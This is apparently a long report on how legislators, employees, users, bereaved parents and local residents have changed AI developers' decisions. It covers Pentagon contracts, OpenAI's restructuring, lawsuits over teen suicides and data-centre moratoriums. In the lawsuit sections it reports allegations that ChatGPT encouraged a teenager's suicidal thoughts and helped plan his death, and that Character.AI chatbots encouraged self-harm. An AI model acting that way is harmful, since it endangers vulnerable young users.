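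Legislators did most of the work. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote both Californian bills. Newsom vetoed the first, then commissioned a panel of academics whose report shaped the second, SB 53. The advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53 included Encode, which young activists founded. In New York, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Encode and its allies count as a grassroots campaign in this report, and their influence is easier to establish than the marchers' because they helped to draft and promote a specific bill that became law. They won less than the marchers wanted, but a developer cannot withdraw a law by publishing a new policy.

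The legislators did not think this was enough. On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of the Californian and New York laws and of a third in Illinois called on all the leading developers to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They were asking companies for much the same thing as the people outside Anthropic's headquarters in March. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei still listed such a framework among his principles for future legislation.

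## When have a developer's own staff and users changed its decisions?

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in 2026 had their employers' support. Other employees have organised against management, mostly over military contracts, and customers have sometimes joined them by switching to competitors. Google's staff got the company out of a Pentagon drone programme in 2018, but Google later withdrew the policy it adopted at the time. Staff and users have since won narrower changes at Microsoft and OpenAI.

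### What insiders can withhold

An engineer who can train large models is hard to replace, and a competitor may hire her if she leaves. Employees also know things that outsiders do not, such as what the company has sold and to whom, and they can use that knowledge in an internal petition or share it with a reporter. Customers know less, but many can switch to a rival in minutes. When a subscriber leaves ChatGPT for Claude, OpenAI loses revenue and Anthropic gains it.

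This leverage has limits. A company can dismiss an employee who protests, and losing one engineer matters less when it is cutting jobs. A boycott can hurt a consumer product, but the disputed contract may be with an army, which has no reason to care what ChatGPT's subscribers think.

### Project Maven

In early 2018 Google employees began circulating a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme for which the company was using AI to analyse footage. They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work, according to Gizmodo (2018). By mid-May nearly 4,000 employees had signed, and about a dozen had resigned or were about to. Gizmodo described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who left complained about how management had treated people's concerns.

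On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 signers received an email that afternoon that began "Today was big". Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravened human rights.

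The staff did not get everything, since Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and its principles left it free to do other work for the military. But the petition very probably caused both changes. Management resisted at first and gave way only after months of protest and a run of resignations. The two concessions matched the staff's two demands, and Amazon and Microsoft, which also sold to the Pentagon, made no similar pledge. Google had little to lose by giving in, because Maven was one contract in a business that depended very little on the Pentagon, and keeping it would have meant losing more of the people who built its AI.

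On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles' list of things it would not build with a promise of due diligence to "align with user goals, social responsibility" and widely accepted principles of international law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights almost meaningless. The change is the clearest rollback of any concession to a campaign against an AI developer. The original list was only a written policy, so Google could drop it without its employees' consent.

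AI was a small part of Google's business in 2018 and central to it by 2025, and governments had become important buyers. Google justified the new principles by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership. It argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments on national security. The timing also suggests a political motive. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. This evidence is circumstantial, and the commercial reasons might have been enough on their own.

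Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had also reduced employees' influence at the company, and that managers now hoped AI could replace some engineers. She said Google had learned from the Maven protest to restrict internal communication. It closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder.

A second dispute in 2026 tested how much leverage employees still had. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, a total that later reached about 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. It had conceded nothing by early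 May, and a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal hoped only for more transparency. The researcher said many colleagues did not know the deal existed.

Google's position was also easier to defend than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so staff could no longer argue that Google was doing something its competitors would not. An engineer who resigned in protest would have had fewer alternative employers. Anthropic, the one developer that had refused, was fighting the government in court over the consequences.

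### Microsoft and the Israeli military

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, asked for much more than Google's employees had. It wants Microsoft to end every contract and partnership with the Israeli military and government that involves Azure, the company's cloud computing service, and to disclose all its ties to the military, according to the group's petition on Action Network's *Microsoft* page. The organisers say more than 2,000 employees signed a petition.

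Microsoft responded mainly by firing people. It fired employees over a vigil in October 2024, two more after they disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary party in April 2025, and another in May after a protest at its developer conference, where demonstrators interrupted at least three executives' talks. Fortune (2025) reported the group's claim that Microsoft was blocking internal emails that mentioned Gaza or Palestine. In August the protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, paddled kayaks to executives' waterfront homes and staged a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four more employees within days. According to RTTNews, a spokesperson cited "serious violations of established company policies" and said the demonstrations had created safety concerns.

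Press reports provided evidence for claims the protesters could not prove. Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in a programme to select bombing targets. Microsoft (2025) reviewed the matter, citing employee and public concerns about media reports, and announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers. On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale. This allegation was more specific, and Microsoft's standard terms forbid such surveillance. Nine days later the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

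On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had cut the unit off from certain cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Smith wrote that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He thanked the newspaper, saying that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not obtain without looking at a customer's data.

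Both The Guardian and the protesters claimed credit for Microsoft's decision. The Guardian's report, reproduced on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* page, attributed the decision directly to the newspaper's own investigation. In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired, called it "validation that direct action works". The evidence favours The Guardian's claim, because Microsoft opened the second review before the encampment and the sit-in, and it cut off the unit The Guardian had named for the conduct The Guardian had described.

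Still, the protesters probably did more than the dates suggest. They had kept raising the subject inside the company for a year before the article, and Microsoft had already carried out one review partly because its employees were concerned. Without the campaign, Microsoft might have investigated more slowly. Smith also addressed his announcement to employees and wrote that he knew many of them cared about the issue. The article probably caused the decision, and the campaign probably made the article harder to ignore.

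Legal risk may have been a third cause. Because the recordings were in the Netherlands, they fell within reach of European courts. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB, reports that Microsoft discovered its Israeli subsidiary's activities exposed it to possible prosecution in Europe. That gave the company a reason to act that was unrelated to its staff.

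The practical effect was small. Israeli military officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data before losing access and had suffered no operational damage, according to Lawfare. Microsoft noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud company. Microsoft continued to sell the Israeli defence ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. One of the fired workers told The Real News Network that the decision "only cuts off a few services to a single military unit".

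The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in 2026 after an investigation that examined, among other things, whether local staff had told headquarters how the unit was using Azure, Daily Sabah reported. In its June *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and described a new channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. These measures could matter in the next dispute, though Microsoft can change them at any time. As of August 2026, it had not met the campaign's main demand, which protesters were still making.

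### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over two limits in their $200 million contract, signed in July 2025, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. Dario Amodei refused on the 26th, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune (2026).

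Anthropic's refusal was its own decision, not the result of a campaign. Fortune (2026) had reported several days earlier that the limits were already in the contract, and the boycott of ChatGPT began to surge only after the refusal. The refusal is useful here mainly as a comparison, because it shows the consequences for a company that faced the same choice and held out.

Hegseth said on 3 March that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The restrictions also covered defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply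 chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Hours after talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's concerns, so the speed of the deal looked bad. Employees questioned the deal publicly, at least one senior employee resigned, and users called for a boycott under the name QuitGPT. Nearly 1,000 workers at OpenAI and Google signed a letter asking both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

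OpenAI changed the contract within three days. It had reached the deal on Friday 27 February, and on Monday 2 March it published additional wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints both versions:

| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
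| Personal data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Covered by the ban |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | Excluded without a new agreement, the Pentagon affirmed |
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred from directing them independently where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The rule on purchased data was the most important addition. A Pentagon office could, for example, buy phone-location records from a data broker and ask a model to list everyone who attended two protests. Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities can lawfully buy such data and feed it to AI systems. The first version of the contract restricted only the monitoring of "private information", and a government lawyer could argue that data on open sale is not private. Under the new wording, the request would breach the contract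 if the office meant to track Americans. If it was looking for foreigners and Americans turned up in the results, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" might excuse it.

The promise about intelligence agencies is less firm. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it, but it does not appear in the new clauses the company published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that, according to people familiar with the deal, the parties had not yet formally signed the new language. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so unpublished terms could weaken the published ones.

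The clause on weapons did not change, although the protesters and the staff letter had objected to autonomous weapons as well as surveillance. It would not forbid a model from directing a type of weapon if the Pentagon's policy did not require human control over it. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to law and policy at the time of signing, so later changes would not loosen it. It also argues that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The second argument is reasonable for now. A Google researcher who opposed his own company's Pentagon deal told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to put in a drone. But a model in the cloud can still help choose targets, which the general permission allows.

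### Did the boycott change the contract?

There is little evidence on cancellations. QuitGPT claimed over 1.5 million participants, counting people who had cancelled subscriptions, shared messages on social media or registered on its website, according to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal*. A later count reached 2.5 million pledges. Even if every pledge came from a different ChatGPT user who left, that would be about a third of 1% of the service's weekly users in August 2025. The loss would matter more if most of them were paying subscribers, but the campaign's figures do not count subscribers separately.

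Independent evidence shows that users reacted, but not how many left ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300% and that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's store. The percentage compares a few days with OpenAI's normal rate of removals, which may be low, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription. Claude's rise is stronger evidence because it means that many people installed it in the same few days, though some were presumably curious about a company in the news and kept ChatGPT too.

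Users and staff together very probably caused the new wording. It came a weekend after the announcement and addressed the gap that critics had found. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal, and admitted to employees that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered". Street protest played no part in the change, because the QuitGPT demonstration of about fifty people outside OpenAI's headquarters took place a day after OpenAI published the new terms.

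It is much harder to separate the users' influence from the staff's, and The Decoder credits both. Altman wrote his explanation for employees before posting it publicly, which suggests that he was at least as worried about them as about subscribers. Specialists who read the contract closely also contributed, since a general complaint about spying would not have produced a clause on commercially acquired data.

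The concession on surveillance required little of either party to the contract. The Pentagon had always insisted that it did not want to spy on Americans, and one of its officials told Axios that the new language proved the dispute with Anthropic was never about mass surveillance. A ban on autonomous weapons would have restricted technology that the department openly wants to develop. This may explain why the critics won a concession on surveillance but none on weapons.

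Google's deal two months later attracted less public anger and had weaker terms. The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee on domestic surveillance, while Google's gave none and required the company to remove safeguards that blocked lawful uses. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in other ways, but it fits the view that the backlash led to OpenAI's extra clauses.

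### OpenAI's restructuring

A campaign in 2025 won firmer terms from OpenAI by working through public officials. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit humanity. To raise money, it later set up a business that the non-profit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit would have received shares and lost control of the business.

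Former OpenAI employees objected that the plan would give investors control of a technology the company itself described as dangerous. In April 2025 several of them joined Nobel laureates and law professors in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Dozens of Californian non-profit groups also pressed their state's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. The campaigners chose these officials because state attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so either official could have gone to court to block the change.

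On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead in October on revised terms. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares and appoints its board. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI accepted these and other conditions in agreements with the two states, which makes them harder to withdraw than Google's principles were.

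This result depended on the power of the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general was already reviewing the plan before the open letter appeared, and Elon Musk was also suing to stop it. The campaigners probably influenced how closely the officials examined the plan and what they asked for, but officials who supervise charities would have had questions about a plan of this size without any campaign. OpenAI's mention of civic leaders is only weak evidence that outside pressure mattered.

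Investors also got much of what they wanted, because OpenAI removed the cap on their profits and became easier to list on a stock exchange. The campaigners had hoped for a non-profit independent enough to overrule the company, but when the restructuring closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control.

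## What have bereaved parents changed in chatbots for the young?

Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots could sue in their own names, whereas the campaigners who objected to OpenAI's restructuring needed attorneys general to act for them. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024, and a year later the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT within five weeks. The parents also helped to pass a California law on companion chatbots. But Garcia's case ended in a settlement and the Raines' is still pending, so neither case has established that a chatbot caused a death.

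### Suing over a defective product

Relatives can bring a wrongful-death claim when they believe someone's unlawful conduct killed a family member. Garcia and the Raines base their claims partly on product liability, the law that covers harm from defective products such as faulty brakes. Its strictest form requires a family to show that a defective design caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

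Authors who sue over training have to prove that a developer copied their books, and people who complain under the GDPR have to show that a company misused their data. Unlike them, bereaved parents have to prove that the finished chatbot hurt someone. This is the hardest part of their case, because a suicide usually has several causes and the company will point to the others. Each death needs its own proof, so the families can't easily join in one class action as the authors did. But their claim is about how the chatbot behaves towards a child, and a court could order the company to change that. Garcia sought an order that would have fundamentally altered Character.AI's chatbots, according to AEI, an American think tank.

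Garcia and Matthew Raine also testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised specific design choices, including a memory feature that she said captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Senators can turn complaints about specific features into legislation much more easily than complaints about AI in general.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

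Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and died in February 2024. His mother alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users like him with realistic characters presented as real people and even as lovers, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which employed both men before they founded Character.AI and later rehired them.

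The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. American courts had rejected many earlier suits that blamed media companies for a young person's death. On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

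On that reasoning, Garcia could win if a safer app would have checked her son's age or kept children out of harmful conversations, but not merely because of what a character had told him. The line between design and expression is hard to draw, since a character's habit of professing love is some of both.

The ruling was preliminary. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, as The Dispatch explained. Conway did dismiss a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her treatment of the First Amendment cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling at once. The law professor Eric Goldman also criticized the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Conway had inferred from concerns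 raised by Google's staff in 2021 that the company might have known the product was defective, and Goldman pointed out that she could not yet consider what Google had since done about those concerns.

The defendants agreed to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas on 7 January 2026, ABC 17 News reported. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it. The parties did not announce the terms. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers said they would work together on young people's safety, but this was only a statement. If the settlement contains binding safeguards, outsiders cannot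 check them. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would decide in this case whether a chatbot is a product or a speaker.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for help with homework. His parents allege that over several months it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

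The Raines allege that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This allegation suits a product liability claim well, because a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a safer design was impossible if it already used one elsewhere in the same product.

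OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November. It argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its protections. A jury would have to decide whether such warnings are enough when the conversation continues after them.

No jury is close to doing so. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with 12 others, over one plaintiffs' lawyer's objection, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. These are the 13 suits whose lawyers claimed credit for GPT-4o's retirement. By July there were about two dozen suits, lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could take years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft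 chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Did the parents cause the changes?

| Date | Parents, courts and officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI tightens limits on sexual conversations with minors |
| 21 May 2025 | Conway lets the case proceed | |
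| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine testify | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | | ChatGPT gets parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 | |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | |
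| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | | The ban takes effect |

The case is strongest for the timing of OpenAI's changes. It published its plans on the day the Raines sued and released the parental controls 34 days later. Some of the work had presumably begun earlier, because a company doesn't draw up such a list in an afternoon. OpenAI wrote that it was speaking out because of recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT in a crisis, which comes close to naming the pressure. The changes also resemble what the Raines asked the court to order, though in a weaker form:

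| The Raines' request | What OpenAI introduced by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verify every user's age | Software that estimates age, with proof required only from adults it wrongly treats as minors |
| Require a parent's consent and provide controls | Optional controls, if parent and teenager link their accounts |
| Tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts to linked parents about signs of acute distress |
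| End conversations about methods of self-harm automatically | Referrals to crisis lines, without an automatic end |
| Submit to independent audits | None |

OpenAI adopted the requests that were least burdensome to it. A parent who links accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off its memory and voice mode. But the parent has to know the controls exist, and the teenager can undo the link, though the parent is notified. OpenAI might have added something similar eventually, since Character.AI already offered parents weekly reports, but the lawsuit very probably made it act sooner.

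Character.AI's ban took longer to come after Garcia sued. The company limited sexual conversations on the day of her suit, according to eWEEK's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, and introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, days after two Texas families sued. The ban came a year after Garcia's suit, six weeks after her testimony and one day after senators proposed making such a ban compulsory. Until it took effect, the company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, and later to less, Fortune (2025) reported.

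Character.AI attributed the ban to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. This doesn't distinguish the parents' influence from the officials', but the officials were partly responding to the parents. Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits therefore probably caused the ban, mostly by bringing in people with more power than the families. The company also had less to lose than "ban" suggests, since it said fewer than a tenth of its users were under 18.

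Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters in January 2026, though neither family had sued it. It had its own scandal after Reuters reported in August 2025 that internal rules had let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Journalists and senators could evidently get a developer to change without a family suing it, though by then the deaths had made the whole industry more exposed.

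### The law that followed

The firmest result is California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it with him. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. They must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

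The word "knows" is the weak point. Suppose a 15-year-old registers as a 19-year-old and the operator never checks. If she mentions suicide, the crisis procedure applies because it covers everybody, but the break reminders and the rule on sexual images don't apply because the operator doesn't know she is a minor. An operator that tries to identify children therefore takes on more duties than one that doesn't.

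Legislators had also weakened SB 243 before passing it. An early version would have required outside audits and banned the unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back to an app. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably harm them. Newsom said AB 1064 might amount to a total ban.

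Other states have followed. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Technology companies have tried to shape these bills so that they don't cover some of the companies' main products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

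Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the "duty of care" that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, giving parents a standard to sue on. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals in August, some on chatbots, and that several senators had called the House version "toothless". The two chambers still have to agree on one text.

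Regulators have gone further than Congress. The Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies in September 2025 as part of a study, which need not lead to a penalty. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, Florida's sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main charge is that OpenAI told parents its products were safe when they were not. This is easier to prove than the Raines' claim, because a state alleging deception doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

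### Do the safeguards work?

There is little independent evidence on whether the chatbots have become safer. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, described conversations from 2025 that Kentucky's attorney general cites, then tried to get similar replies from the app and failed. One reporter's attempt is only weak evidence of improvement. OpenAI has published more systematic figures. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 77% for the previous version, though the company wrote the test and graded it with software. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people, so even a small failure rate affects many of them.

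OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind the Raines describe. The attorneys general complain that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. A teenager can avoid linked parental controls by logging out or opening another account, and protection then depends on whether the software estimates their age correctly.

Estimating users' ages more accurately requires collecting more information about them. Character.AI combines its own age model with outside services such as Persona, which can ask for a photograph or an identity document. Adults whom the software mistakes for children also have to prove their age. In Pennsylvania, where the House passed a companion-chatbot bill in September 2026, a senior Republican objected that the bill was invasive, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety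 bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). Ambrose, who writes for a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that age verification and blanket bans have already failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. A civil-liberties group objects to a federal proposal on different grounds in Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

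The objection about lost support is the most serious, because the young people most attached to a chatbot are often the ones with nobody else to talk to. An alert to a parent can also make things worse for a child who is afraid of that parent. But Garcia and the Raines describe children who confided in a chatbot and got no further help from it. Nobody has measured which group is larger. The answer probably differs between a general assistant that can refer a child to a crisis line and a character that plays a lover, and a ban is easier to justify for the character.

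### A ban that a buyer could lift

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", which suggests the lawsuits contributed (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. The company's standard sale contract included none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

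On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), no under-18 accounts or their data will transfer, and the buyer is committed to high safety standards. Excluding the old accounts protects the teenagers who held them, but the new owner could let other teenagers open accounts and chat. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes the company's effort to sell its assets free of existing claims. Such a sale would generally leave the buyer with no liability for earlier harm. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and could still write the states' conditions into the order approving it.

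## What has local opposition to data centres won?

People who live near a planned data centre can act before anyone builds it, unlike the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI after a child had come to harm, because the company needs permission from officials they elect. American campaigners have won more than 300 local pauses on construction and a one-year statewide pause in New York. But an audit of the local pauses found that they would probably delay only three projects, and companies still expect to open far more capacity in 2027 than they opened in 2025.

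### Why neighbours have a say

A data centre is a building full of computers. AI developers use the largest ones to train models and run them for users, and they build their own or rent space from specialist companies. One gigawatt supplies about a million American homes, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so a 100-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 100,000 homes.

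A company that wants to build a data centre on farmland needs the county board to rezone the land for industry, the local water utility to supply the cooling system, and the power company to connect the site under a state commission's rules. A refusal at any of these stages can stop the project. Voters elect the county board. Some states also elect the commissioners, and in the others an elected governor usually appoints them. A board member who ignores opposition at a packed hearing may lose the next election, a risk that AI developers' chief executives don't face.

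The number of active groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026). They exist in 49 states, and most want to keep electricity bills down, protect their water and avoid noise. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited the same concerns when she announced the state's data centre pause, saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

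### Seattle and Jay

On 9 June 2026 Seattle's city council voted unanimously to freeze large new data centres after receiving more than 98,000 emails, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, an article by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment to data centres. Council members only had to decide that the city should not have more large data centres for now, whereas noyb has to show a breach of the law when it complains about a developer.

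The same local power can also help a project, as it did in Jay, a town in western Maine. An explosion destroyed a boiler at Jay's paper mill in 2020, and the mill closed in 2023, when it made up an estimated 22% of the town's tax base. The town then worked for two years on a $550 million plan to turn the site into a data centre. The plan promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and by April 2026 the project was under contract and had several of its permits.

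That month Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have stopped permits for any data centre above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Our Power, a campaign group, had helped organise nearly 6,880 letters to elected officials, according to News From The States. The bill made no exception for the project in Jay. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to Governor Janet Mills in support of the project, and she vetoed the bill on 24 April.

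In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by her office, Mills said she supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. Seth Berry, who runs Our Power, called this "a pretext and a poor excuse". The letters from Jay show that her reason was real. But to protect one project, she left the rest of Maine without a moratorium, and she offered a council to study data centres but did not propose a new bill with the exemption. Supporters of LD 307 were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

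On the same day, Mills signed a separate bill that bars data centres from the state's business tax incentives. The law is binding, but it does much less than the campaigners wanted. Berry said that Mainers would now fight "community by community". That approach suits towns that can do without a data centre's taxes, but it won't stop one from being built in a place like Jay.

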